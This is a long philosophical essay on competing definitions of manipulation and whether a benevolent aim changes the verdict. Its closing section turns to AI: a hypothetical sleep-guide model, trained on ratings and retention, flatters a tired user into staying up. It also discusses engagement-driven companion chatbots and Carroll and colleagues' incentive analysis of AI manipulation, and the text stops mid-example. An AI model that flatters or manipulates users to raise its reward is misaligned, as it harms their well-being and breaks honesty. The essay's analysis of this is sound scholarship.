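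Now suppose you put on the same record because you want to borrow your flatmate's car and she is more generous when she is happy. That does seem a little manipulative. Klenk's definition treats the two cases alike, since in both you chose the music for its effect on her mood. Noggle can separate them more easily because he asks, in a passage that Cohen quotes, whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's situation as she makes her decision. You aren't trying to make her judgement worse when you only want to cheer her up, but when you want the car, you may be trying to make her overlook the dent you left in it last time.

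Klenk's view may also exclude some cases of manipulation. In another of Cohen's cases, Michael advises Rachel to pause her job search and take a master's degree. The advice is excellent, and he gives it for that reason. He plans to do the same, but he knows that Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does. So he explains the idea in a flat voice, hoping she won't guess his plans. Cohen thinks this is manipulative. Yet Michael chose the flat voice so that Rachel could respond to the good reasons he was giving her, which is very close to what Klenk asks of an honest persuader.

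## Asking how the influence works

When Michael hides his plans from Rachel, he wants her to take good advice for good reasons. If he still seems manipulative, that may be because of how his influence works, since he steers around a compulsion of hers without telling her. On a process-based account, the method makes an influence manipulative, so it shouldn't matter who uses the method or why, and a kind aim could at most excuse the manipulation. Most process-based accounts have this implication, but in a few the influencer's motives still matter.

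### Getting round a person's reason

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, writes that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, is the clearest example. A cinema flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience buy Coke without having thought about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such stories almost certainly exaggerate what the technique can do.

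Conditioning can bypass reason too. Noggle uses a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Suppose the students had instead used the same trick to get him away from a draughty window because they were worried about his health. They would have done him good, but he still could not have given a reason for moving. If the prank is manipulative because it bypasses his reason, the kind version is manipulative too.

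Noggle can treat some well-meant influences differently from ill-meant ones that use the same method. He counts the psychologist's conditioning as therapy because he looks at where the psychologist is trying to lead the patient. Someone who defines manipulation as bypassing reason must either call the conditioning manipulation or find another difference, such as the patient's request for treatment.

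Eric Cave applies a similar idea to unconscious motives. He calls a person's conscious pro-attitudes "concerns", and defines motive manipulation as influence that works by engaging motives other than these. Suppose the man with the cough has never admitted to himself how much he wanted his late father's approval. His sister knows this, and mentions over lunch that Dad never missed a check-up. He makes an appointment that afternoon and thinks he has simply got round to it. This is motive manipulation, and it would be just as much so if the owner of the private clinic had made the same remark to get the fee. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

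However, very little would count as manipulation if it had to bypass reason completely. According to the encyclopedia, none of the ten tactics Irving might try on Tonya would qualify. For example, when he makes her feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do, though the guilt weighs on her.

Joseph Raz describes manipulation more loosely. He says that, unlike coercion, it doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one reading, this means that a manipulator brings non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. By that standard, Irving's guilt trip does count as manipulation, whatever his reasons for it.

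But many influences that seem innocent are also non-rational in this sense, including wearing a suit to an interview and showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does. Moral persuasion often is too. A teacher who asks a bully to imagine how he would feel if his classmates did the same to him appeals more to his feelings than to facts, and hardly anyone would call her manipulative.

If we reply that "manipulation" is a neutral word and that these are harmless instances of it, we still have to explain what makes other instances harmful. A better reply is that emotions can be rational, since fear is a sensible response to a real risk of lung cancer. But then we need to know which emotional appeals are rational and which are manipulative, and this is close to the question we hoped to answer with the idea of bypassing reason. If we say that an emotional appeal is fair when the emotion fits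 the situation, we are relying on Noggle's ideals again.

### Influence that does not track reasons

In his 2018 chapter "Paternalistic Manipulation", Gorin defines manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. He doesn't think it has to bypass or subvert anyone's rationality.

A smoke alarm tracks smoke if it sounds when there is smoke and stays silent when there isn't. The nurse's flirting doesn't track her patient's reasons, because it would get him to take any pills, including useless ones. He may still be reasoning well, since he likes her attention and taking his pills is a good way to get it.

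Her good intentions don't seem to change this. But suppose she is conscientious and flirts only when a patient really needs the medicine. If the pills had been useless, she wouldn't have flirted and he wouldn't have taken them. In a sense his behaviour does track his reasons, but through her judgement rather than his own. If that were enough to keep an influence from being manipulation, a kind and well-informed aim could do so, since someone who knows and wants what is good for you will try to influence you only when you have reason to do what they want.

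Gorin's description of rational persuasion suggests that he wouldn't accept this, because he requires the persuader's means to connect reliably with reasons, and the nurse's means is flirting. It would also be odd to say that the patient is responding to his reasons when he has unknowingly left all the thinking about them to the nurse.

### Influence the person does not notice

Other philosophers think manipulation has to be hidden. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware described it as influence that the affected person doesn't know about or doesn't understand. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give the best-known recent version in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They say a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily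 become so by trying to work out what was affecting her.

This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who argue with us or threaten us usually let us know what they are doing, whereas we learn about manipulation afterwards, if at all, and then feel played. It also explains why lying is such a common way to manipulate. If you want your partner to clean the house, you can falsely say that your mother is coming to visit. Your partner then makes a sensible decision without knowing what really prompted it.

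Susser and colleagues say that a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating people, because the placement is meant to work outside their awareness and takes advantage of a bias in how they choose. They add that some greater benefit may justify it. So they treat the manager's kind aim as relevant only to whether the placement is justified, not to whether it is manipulative.

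They do distinguish nudges that exploit a weakness from nudges that try to correct one. A nutrition label, for example, might correct one by getting shoppers to slow down and think. The manager probably can't say that he is correcting the children's weakness for crisps, because he is only using another weakness, their habit of taking whatever is in front of them, to counteract it. The children eat better but don't choose any more thoughtfully. Wanting someone's decisions to turn out well for her is not enough to correct a weakness in how she makes them.

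The standard objection is that much manipulation is obvious. Nagging is impossible to miss, and Janice may know exactly what her father is doing when he tells her how frightened her parents will be. Susser and colleagues reply that people who tempt or guilt others openly have usually tried and failed to hide what they were doing. They argue that a person who notices the influence can take it into account like any other factor in her decision.

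This reply doesn't work well for all the cases Klenk has collected, because knowing about an influence isn't always enough to let a person deal with it. In one case, which he takes from Gorin, an employee tries to get a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to start drinking again, so that she will lose a promotion to him. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes the pleasures of being drunk, and makes no secret of why. In another, a marketing expert called Zaire sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She hadn't planned to have children, knows precisely how the targeting works, and does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to have doubts anyway.

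Klenk also objects that hidden-influence accounts make manipulation depend too much on the person being influenced. Suppose a car salesman tells a customer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model. On these accounts, if the customer sees through this, the salesman hasn't manipulated him, although he did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. Klenk worries that people will then blame victims for not noticing, and that governments will teach the public to be vigilant when they should be restraining manipulators.

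This objection is weaker than the cases. Susser and colleagues can say that the salesman attempted to manipulate the customer, just as a pickpocket has attempted theft if his victim feels the hand in his pocket. We also don't usually blame victims of theft for being less observant.

If manipulation must be hidden, a well-meaning person can avoid it by being open about her method. The daughter who put the drawing of Grandpa in hospital on the fridge could tell her father, "I put that there to scare you into taking your tablets." The drawing might work as well as before, but she would no longer be manipulating him. A drug company that sent him the drawing with an equally frank note wouldn't be manipulating him either, so the daughter avoids manipulation because she is frank, not because she loves him.

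### How much reflection is enough

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he calls an influence on someone's choices manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the person's ability to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a sign warning of deer on the road clearly isn't, and a vivid presentation about the advantages of a particular mortgage is somewhere in between.

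Sunstein includes the word "sufficiently" because much harmless influence involves little reflection, as when a friend describes a plan in a cheerful voice. He explains in a footnote that the word refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether anyone was justified in preventing it. Police who trick a kidnapper to save a child are therefore right to do so but still manipulate him, even if they engage his capacity for reflection as much as he deserves.

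Sunstein treats well-meaning officials in the same way. Suppose they announce that failing to do a certain thing will triple people's risk of dying of heart disease, when the risk would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. The statement is true, and the officials want people to live longer. But they have chosen a description that alarms people far more than the plain figures would. He thinks this is manipulative, at least mildly, though it might be justified if it saved enough lives.

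His verdicts on loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than we welcome equal gains, look less even-handed. If a government tells people how much money they will lose by not saving energy, he thinks this is probably not manipulation, because they can still weigh the costs and benefits. But he thinks it reasonable to say that banks manipulated customers when they promoted expensive overdraft programmes with the words "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". He describes the banks' use of loss aversion as self-interested, and that motive could explain the difference. But he also says that the banks were trying to cause alarm. If alarm left their customers less able to think, that would explain the difference whatever the banks' motive, and a charity that caused as much alarm for a good cause would be manipulating people too.

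The influencer's purpose matters to Sunstein in one other way. He says that taking someone to lunch to put her in a good mood isn't manipulation if you aren't trying to influence her choices. By this reasoning, you manipulate your flatmate if you play the record because you want to borrow her car, but not if you only want to cheer her up. The difference depends on whether you are trying to influence her choices, not on whether you are being kind. If you played the record because she eats properly only when she is cheerful, you would again be trying to influence a choice without appealing to her judgement.

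Sunstein also remarks that a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. A kind aim could make a difference here, since he allows that people may be grateful for a deception if the deceiver meant to help them. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea propose a related way to measure the degree of manipulation, a "hypothetical disclosure test". Suppose the friend admitted to the man with the cough that she had made up the figure of one half because she was worried about him. He might forgive her at once, but he would stop believing the figure. Her kindness would affect how he felt about the influence without making it any more likely to work once disclosed.

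Graphic health warnings are a hard case for Sunstein's definition, because officials design them to produce an immediate emotional response. He thinks we need to find out what people understand after seeing them. If many people understand the risks better, there is a good argument that the warnings aren't manipulative. The aim of saving lives wouldn't settle whether they are. A United States trial court that examined such warnings for cigarette packets counted their purpose against them, saying that the pictures were calculated to make people quit, which is a different objective from giving them facts. The court was deciding a free-speech case, not defining manipulation, but its reasoning shows that a benevolent aim can make an influence look less like plain information.

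Klenk objects that we can't say how much reflection is sufficient without already having a theory of how people ought to influence one another. Someone whose theory gives parents or doctors more latitude than salesmen could require less reflection when the influence comes from a parent or doctor, and would then find less manipulation in what they do. Sunstein's footnote rules out lowering the standard merely because an influence is justified, but it doesn't specify where to set the standard.

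### Influence that nobody can avoid

Some people defend nudges by pointing out that influence is often unavoidable. A surgeon who tells a patient about an operation can say that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. If she gives both figures, she still has to give one first. A cafeteria manager likewise has to put something at eye level. Since they can't help influencing people, the argument goes, they don't manipulate anyone by choosing the influence that does the most good.

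The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late. Somebody was going to bump the rival anyway, but that obviously doesn't excuse Jones. Similarly, nobody is entitled to use non-rational influences on purpose just because they are all around us.

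Jones is selfish, and the surgeon may not be. So suppose that Jones sees a stranger dozing on her feet at her stop, and bumps her towards the door to help her get off. This seems much better because he is helping her, not because somebody would have bumped her anyway. A surgeon who wants to defend her choice of words must likewise rely on what she is trying to do for the patient, or on how well the patient understands the figures, rather than on the fact that she had to say something.

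But the story doesn't prove that she manipulates him. Jones could have avoided elbowing anyone, whereas a surgeon who knows about framing can't choose her words without knowing their likely effect. Even if she tossed a coin, she would be deciding to let chance influence him.

Sunstein applies the argument from unavoidability to some influences but not others. He says that we can't do without default rules, such as a printer's setting for double-sided pages, and that an official who picks one openly isn't manipulating people. But he counts the claim about tripled risk as manipulative, even though every description of a risk has to frame it somehow.

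### Pressure from someone who means well

Nagging and emotional blackmail are easier to explain if manipulation can be a form of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than a person can reasonably resist. They give an early example of manipulation for someone's own good, in which a physician will be upset if a patient refuses a drug the patient needs.

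On this account, whether the physician's influence counts as manipulation depends on how hard he is to resist. His good will doesn't make him easier to resist, and it may make him harder to resist, because a patient can ignore a salesman's annoyance more easily than the disappointment of a doctor who has looked after him for twenty years. The account also covers the wife who threatens to sulk, whom Noggle's 1996 account had trouble counting as a manipulator.

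Pressure alone may not make an influence manipulative, though. A landlord who truthfully says that he will offer a flat to someone else on Friday puts pressure on a tenant to decide, but he needn't be manipulating the tenant. In 1978 Joel Rudinow suggested that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at a weakness that he supposes will leave the other person unable to resist. Sher (2011), in *A Framework for Assessing Immorally Manipulative Marketing Tactics*, similarly counts a tactic as manipulative if a marketer intends it to undermine people's normal decision-making, either by deceiving them or by playing on a vulnerability the marketer believes they have. Sher thinks such a tactic is wrong unless "redemptive" moral considerations outweigh the wrong. A kind aim might be one of these considerations, but a tactic redeemed in this way would still be manipulative.

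Michael Kligman and Charles Culver also consider the physician's intentions. They say that an attempt to influence someone becomes manipulative when its main purpose shifts from convincing him in good faith to engineering his agreement by pressure. If a doctor is still trying to convince her patient and her distress merely shows in her face, she isn't manipulating him. But good faith here means sincerely trying to convince him, and a devoted doctor may have stopped doing that because she is so anxious for him to take the drug.

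Most of these writers think pressure is only one form of manipulation. One could therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but according to the encyclopedia, this doesn't explain what the two have in common.

### Hiding what one is after

Motives matter more directly if manipulators have to conceal them. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), Radim Belohrad argues that a manipulator always presents intentions that differ from her real ones. Iago, for example, wants Othello to think of him as a friend.

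Suppose two physicians each tell a patient, "I want you to get better, and I'll be very upset if you don't take this." One means it, but the other gets a commission on the drug and doesn't care whether it works. The patient feels the same pressure from both and takes the drug for the same reason. On Belohrad's view, only the physician with the commission is manipulating the patient, because only she is presenting a false motive. A kind aim can therefore help someone avoid manipulating others, because she can usually be open about it.

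A benevolent aim doesn't always help someone avoid manipulation. A physician who earns a commission could also avoid it, by telling the patient about the commission. And kind people often hide their purposes, especially from those who hate being looked after. For example, a son might ask his proud mother to "test" a stairlift for a neighbour because she would refuse one for herself. He is concealing his intention out of kindness.

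We also need to know which intentions count. The friend who exaggerates the risk of cancer openly wants the man to see a doctor, and he knows that she cares about his health. If only her ultimate purpose matters, she conceals nothing and isn't manipulating him. But she also pretends to be telling him the truth while intending to frighten him with a false figure. It would be strange to ignore this intention, since it is the one she most needs to hide.

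Gregory Whitfield's *On the concept of political manipulation* (2020) defines manipulation by two conditions. The manipulator tries to get someone to want or do something other than what he takes that person's will to be, and he uses methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. One of Whitfield's cases is a lobbying organisation that makes its marketing material look like utility bills so that people pay attention to it. A cancer charity could send screening invitations in envelopes that look like they contain utility bills. If the charity states its purpose plainly in the letter inside, it has hidden that purpose only until the reader opens the envelope, and it would find the purpose hard to deny afterwards.

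The condition about the person's will also excludes some helpers from Whitfield's definition. When Irving tries to stop Tonya from going back to her abusive partner, he may believe that she really wants to stay away. If so, he isn't trying to move her away from her will as he understands it, and he doesn't meet the definition even if he hides what he is doing. If he thought that she now wanted to go back, his concern for her safety wouldn't exempt him.

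Open manipulation is a problem for both philosophers. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone obviously wants one, and children who press a classmate to smoke don't hide what they want him to do. Whitfield answers that manipulators need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly. But it is hard to see how the teenager could plausibly deny wanting the phone, or why his nagging would be less manipulative if he couldn't.

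An influence may be manipulative even if whoever is behind it is honest about its purpose. Sunstein imagines a cinema chain announcing that its trailers will contain subliminal advertisements, and thinks that people could still fairly object. If the messages told people to eat more vegetables, and the chain said so before every film, its aim would be kind and openly stated, but the audience still couldn't see the messages or think about them as they took effect.

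## Asking what the influence does to the person

If subliminal messages about vegetables worked, people would leave the cinema wanting carrots without knowing why, and they might end up healthier. On effect-based accounts, whether an influence is manipulative depends on results like these, but it matters which result is used, because an influence can make someone reason badly and still benefit them. The man with the cough believed a false figure and was far more frightened than he should have been, but he also saw a doctor, which he had reason to do.

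Two variations on his story test these accounts. In the first, his friend's influence fails. He looks up the figure, finds that the risk is about one in a hundred, and stays at home, no more worried than before. In the second, he hears the false figure from a cousin who dislikes him and wants to spoil his holiday. He panics and goes to a doctor, who finds a small tumour early enough to remove it.

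### Making someone deliberate worse

In 2015 Jason Hanna suggested that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". This definition requires the influencer to use these means on purpose, but doesn't require him to want the target to deliberate badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hanna among those who judge faults by an objective standard.

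On this view, even a sincere influencer can manipulate someone. Mike really thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty about visiting New York, but he manipulates her if that much guilt is inappropriate and distorts her decision. The preacher who frightens a girl of seventeen with descriptions of hell also manipulates her if hell doesn't exist. If it does exist, her terror may be entirely appropriate. We would therefore have to settle whether hell exists before we could say whether he is manipulating her, which we wouldn't have to do if we judged him by his own ideals.

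The sister who misread an article is harder to classify. Her brother's belief is objectively false, but she seems to use no non-rational means, since quoting a statistic is an ordinary way of giving someone a reason. The lying friend, however, quotes the same statistic. If we say that only the friend's means are non-rational, we are relying on what each woman knows, so our answer again depends on the influencer's mind. Hanna could perhaps leave lies to another account, because he allows that his description may fit only certain types of manipulation.

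A kind aim is not a criterion in Hanna's definition, though it may lead people to choose means that improve deliberation. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs might help a smoker who has never taken the risk seriously to weigh it properly. They would help him just as much if a company displayed them to sell nicotine patches.

It is also unclear what "worse" should be measured against. Children who grab whatever the cafeteria puts in front of them think no less about their lunch when it is salad than when it is crisps. Their deliberation is no worse than it would otherwise have been, but it falls well short of the ideal.

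The case of the man with the cough raises a different problem, because he made a better decision when his belief was less accurate. He first thought there was no risk, which was closer to the truth than the one half he later believed. If better deliberation meant deliberation that led to a better choice, kind people with good judgement would seldom manipulate anyone. Hanna's wording suggests that we should judge the quality of the thinking instead. In that case, if lying is a non-rational means, both the friend and the cousin manipulate the man, and the discovery of the tumour doesn't affect this. When the friend's lie fails, she has only tried to manipulate him.

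### Causing a mistake

Noggle's Mistake Account also centres on a fault in the person's thinking. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his 2025 book, he defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Including processes widens the account to cover techniques such as setting a high asking price to draw a buyer's final offer upwards, which Cohen lists. The buyer may have no false beliefs about the house, but he has let an arbitrary number affect his offer.

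This short definition doesn't mention intention. Noggle's earlier paper, *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), defined manipulation as an *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake. The two wordings classify cases differently, but this doesn't show that he has given up the intention requirement. The publisher's summary also describes manipulators as using psychological levers to get us to do what they want, and the book has a chapter called "Perspective, Intent, and Manipulation".

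*Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen 2023) describes a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Customers would make the same mistake if a company used blue dye because it was cheapest and had never heard of the association. Under the 2025 definition, taken literally, this second company manipulates its customers too, and the sister manipulates her brother. The 2020 definition has the more natural result that neither manipulates anyone, because neither is trying to cause a mistake.

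The friend whose lie fails causes no mistake, so she manipulates nobody under the 2025 definition, but she does make the attempt that the 2020 paper describes. The cousin's lie fits both accounts. But suppose the man has learned over the years to divide the cousin's figures by fifty. He hears "one half", concludes that the risk is about one in a hundred, and sensibly makes an appointment. The lie has corrected his thinking, so an account that requires an actual mistake can't count it as manipulation, even though the cousin wanted to terrify him.

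### Pressure and weakness of will

Nagging and sulking don't obviously cause mistakes, since the person often knows exactly what is going on. Noggle answers that such pressure works only when the person gives in out of weakness of will, or akrasia, which philosophers usually understand as acting against one's own judgement about what is best. *Backsliding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives Alfred Mele's example of Jack, who has concluded that he ought to stay at home and study, even taking into account how much fun a party will be. He learns nothing new, but he goes anyway.

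A teenager's nagging could work in a similar way. His father thinks the boy shouldn't have a new phone, but giving in would get the father a quiet evening right away, and people tend to choose a smaller good now over a larger one later. Michael Cholbi adds that resisting temptation may wear people down until they form intentions that don't reflect what they really value.

On this account, some well-meant pressure surprisingly doesn't count as manipulation. Suppose the husband whose wife threatens to sulk already thinks he should see a doctor, but keeps putting it off because he would rather watch television. He is weak-willed before she threatens him, and her threat gets him to do what he judges best. As long as he dreads the sulking no more than it deserves, she causes no mistake and may even correct one. If he had decided after careful thought that the appointment wasn't worth his time,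 and still thought so when he gave in, she would be manipulating him, even if her concern for his health were the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that people will be convinced by Noggle's claim about weakness of will, and cites the criticism of it in Cohen's 2025 book. Cohen also replies to Noggle in "On Noggle's 'Mistake Account'", written for the exchange edited by De Marco and Davies. The difficulty shows in a case that Cohen takes from Barnhill and uses in 2023 to show that manipulation can be open. Your partner wants to go camping and you don't. The two of you have agreed to decide such things without the children, but during the discussion your partner asks them whether they would like to go, and they cheer. You now think, rightly, that letting them down would be worse than a weekend in a tent.

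Your partner seems to have manipulated you, but you aren't acting against your judgement. Noggle could define weakness of will differently, such as by following Richard Holton, who defines it as acting against a resolution. If you had resolved to stay at home, you would be breaking that resolution. But people often abandon resolutions for good reasons, and it would be odd to count every such change as a mistake.

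Noggle might do better to say that your partner manipulated the situation rather than you, by making staying at home a worse option. This is plausible for the camping trip, but it may also imply that a lot of ordinary emotional blackmail doesn't manipulate the person, since a wife who promises to sulk if her husband stays at home also changes what will happen if he does.

### Falling short at one's own expense

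Barnhill (2014) defines manipulation as direct influence that makes someone fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion. Her definition also requires that the person fall short in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or likely to be against it in the present context.

Harrison illustrates this with malice. Intense malice that a person can barely control is typically bad for her, so influencing her by appealing to it is manipulative. Cold, tightly controlled malice isn't typically bad for the person who has it, and appealing to it needn't be manipulative, though it may be where acting on it would harm her.

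On this definition, whether an influence benefits someone can affect whether it counts as manipulation. Suppose a teacher tells a nervous pupil that she is better prepared for an exam than she is, and that slightly too much confidence typically helps nervous pupils and is likely to help this one. Noggle's accounts count this as manipulation because the teacher intentionally gave the pupil a false belief. Barnhill's doesn't, because this kind of error doesn't work against the pupil's interests. The result would be the same if the teacher wanted only a bonus for good results, because the definition doesn't consider motive.

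The word "typically" makes it harder to exempt an influence because a single use of it was kind. Being badly wrong about one's chances of having cancer is typically against one's interests, so the friend manipulates the man even if this particular error does him good. The words "or likely" don't change this, because they add a second way for an influence to qualify as manipulation, and a benefit in the present context doesn't stop it from qualifying in the first way. For the same reason, the cousin manipulates him even though the lie may have saved his life. If only the outcome for him mattered, the cousin's lie would not count as manipulation, because of a tumour that nobody knew about.

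However, whether a fault is typically bad for people depends on how we describe it. We could describe the man's fault as "believing a false medical statistic", which sounds typically bad for people, or as "overestimating a risk enough to have a symptom checked", which sounds like it might typically be good for them, at least if the check is cheap and safe. Someone who wants to defend the friend will naturally choose the second description, so the definition needs a way to choose between them that doesn't already depend on whether we think she manipulated him.

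Barnhill can still count the flirting nurse as a manipulator, because it isn't in the patient's interest to need flirting before he takes his medicine. This reply depends on how the nurse influences him, not on the outcome. But he may have had this need before he met her. To say that her flirting makes him fall short, and doesn't just take advantage of a shortcoming he already had, we may need to add that it leads him to take the medicine for a poor reason on this occasion.

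Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, doubts that manipulation has to conflict with a person's interests or plans. A little nudging might stop him from booking a transatlantic flight as soon as travel restrictions ease. This could serve his aim of living carbon-neutrally, but he thinks at least some such nudges manipulate people. The example counts against any view that requires an actual conflict with someone's interests. It less clearly counts against Barnhill, who could say that the nudge makes him inattentive in a way that usually goes against people's interests.

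Some influences involve neither a mistake nor a loss. In Cohen's example of an open-label placebo, a doctor gives a patient pills and tells her that they are placebos. Cohen calls this manipulation that the manipulator openly admits. But the patient knows what she is taking, and she may feel better for it, since there is growing evidence that such pills can still work. Under an account that requires a mistake or a loss, the doctor therefore hasn't manipulated her.

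### Going against what the person wants

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin proposed identifying manipulation by asking whether an interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the person's putative will, meaning what we may presume that person wants. If manipulation requires both, a surprise party for someone who loves surprises isn't manipulation, even though her friends lied to her about it.

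By this test, a kind influencer may not be manipulating, but only if she knows what the other person wants. A son who tricks his mother into trying a stairlift after she has firmly refused one deceives her against her will, even if he is right that it would be good for her. Open nagging isn't manipulation by this test, whatever the motive.

We might presume more than one will for the man with the cough. He wants to be healthy, he doesn't want to see a doctor, and he probably doesn't want anyone to lie to him about cancer. The friend's lie serves the first wish and goes against the other two. If the wish not to be lied to is enough, Goodin's second question will rarely excuse a deception, except in cases like the surprise party. If only the wish to be healthy matters, the friend isn't manipulating him, and the cousin may not be either, since the same lie gets the man the treatment he would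 have wanted. If the friend's lie fails, the answer depends on whether an unsuccessful lie still counts as an interference, and Goodin's questions don't mention success.

Vance Kasten, also writing in 1980, said that manipulation occurs when what people intend to do differs in kind from what they actually do, and the difference is traceable to someone who misled them. The woman who withdraws her savings for a supposed police investigation fits this well, because she means to help catch a thief but instead gives her money to one. The man with the cough fits less well, because he meant to have his cough checked and did. Well-meant deception often resembles his case, since a kind liar usually wants the other person to succeed in what the lie gets him to do.

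### Being manipulated when nobody intended it

If only the effect on the person matters, perhaps manipulation doesn't require a manipulator. Harrison reports that Allen Wood accepts this, since circumstances can make an alternative less attractive just as people can. Baron objects to the parallel claim that coercion doesn't require a person to do it. Being forced across the road by a barking dog is different from being forced across by a person, and "coercion" seems the wrong word for what the dog does. Harrison adds that a person who threatens you may also wrong you and take away some of your dignity, which a dog can't do.

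Klenk tries to treat being manipulated as being wronged, without requiring that anyone intended the wrong. He distinguishes manipulative behaviour, which is what an influencer does, from manipulated behaviour, which is what the influenced person does, thinks or feels as a result. On his account, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago's scheming is one such injustice. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still complain about how he came to have it. If he had formed the same belief because of a bad dream, it would have been tragic, but nobody would have wronged him, so he wouldn't have been manipulated.

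Klenk also applies the account to oppression, drawing on work by the philosopher David Enoch. Martha Nussbaum has described the life of Vasanti, a woman in India who spent years in an abusive marriage and came to think of abuse as a normal part of a woman's life. On Klenk's view, Vasanti's belief is manipulated because the injustice of her situation explains why she has it, even if nobody set out to give it to her.

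Much depends on what counts as explaining something "in the right way". Klenk considers a hostage who develops a passion for the piano because there is nothing else in the cellar. He argues that her passion is not manipulated, because it would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice. Perhaps she would have taken up the piano if a snowstorm had trapped her there. But Othello would also have become jealous if a maid had accidentally left the handkerchief in Cassio's room, and Klenk wants to say that Othello was manipulated. He admits that a full defence would need a longer discussion of explanation.

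On this account, the man with the cough was manipulated into seeing the doctor, even though the visit saved him, because the cousin's lie wrongs him and explains why he went. The same is true of the friend's kind lie, if it wrongs him too. When her lie fails, none of his behaviour is manipulated, but she may still have behaved manipulatively. If his sister wasn't careless in reading the article, she does him no injustice, so his false belief isn't manipulated.

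Many kind influences are less obviously unjust than a lie about cancer. Klenk replies that wherever we are prepared to call behaviour manipulated, we will find some injustice, though it may be trivial and the behaviour may be acceptable or welcome all things considered. This makes the account hard to refute, but also hard to apply. To decide whether the father who takes his tablets because of his grandson's drawing has been manipulated, we first need to know whether his daughter wronged him by putting it on the fridge. Klenk would say that she did, slightly, because she didn't care whether the drawing showed her father any reasons. Someone who thinks she had a stronger duty to protect his health than to give him an explanation will disagree and so, on Klenk's account, will also disagree about whether he was manipulated.

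## Deciding whose aim counts when the influencer is an AI system

When a daughter puts her son's drawing on the fridge to get her father to take his tablets, the aim is hers, because she chose the drawing and could tell us why. The guide's message at 11:40 p.m. has no single author. A company sells the guide, engineers designed it, a training process shaped its model, and the model generated the words. We have to decide where to look for the message's aim before we can say whether it was kind.

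### One guide and four possible aims

Suppose the founder of the company slept badly for years and wants to spare other people the same. Her company also has to pay its staff, so it needs users to keep subscribing. In Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), W. Jared Parmer argues that a company can have a purpose even if its design teams work half-independently and nobody embraces the purpose wholeheartedly. A product usually has some core directive behind it, such as a general plan for making money from a certain kind of customer.

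The engineers want users to put their phones away at a sensible hour, but they can't see whether anybody slept, so they measure something else. They first use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give the guide's replies, and later switch to retention, the share of users who still subscribe after three months. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever raises the chosen number, and that number may have little to do with sleep.

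Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a goal can appear there too. Suppose the user tells the guide one night that she has had an awful day and wants to watch one more episode. The model writes in its reasoning that she is under stress and that a treat would be good for her, so the guide tells her she has earned it. She gives the reply a thumbs up and falls asleep at two in the morning.

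The founder's purpose, the engineers' intention and the model's stated reasoning are all kind in this story, but the rating went up because the guide told a tired woman what she wanted to hear. Training for retention could be worse, because a user who learns to sleep well no longer needs the guide and may cancel. It could favour replies that help her a little and keep her coming back.

A similar gap exists in products already on sale. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) calls it ironic that companies market companion chatbots as providers of care and friendship while using designs that can undermine users' well-being. According to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), AI companions encourage engagement while their platforms develop ways to charge for it, such as limiting how much dialogue a user gets.

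### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how a system might manipulate people without its designers intending it to. They describe incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four things a definition of manipulation could draw on, but they don't propose a single definition.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, relevant features of the world, and the rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from a decision to a reward through some feature of the world, the system has an incentive to control that feature.

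Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender. Let *a*₁ be the video that the feed shows a user now, *s*₂ her state of mind when she next picks up her phone, and *r*₂ the number of minutes she then spends watching. The video affects her state of mind, which affects how long she watches:

*a*₁ → *s*₂ → *r*₂

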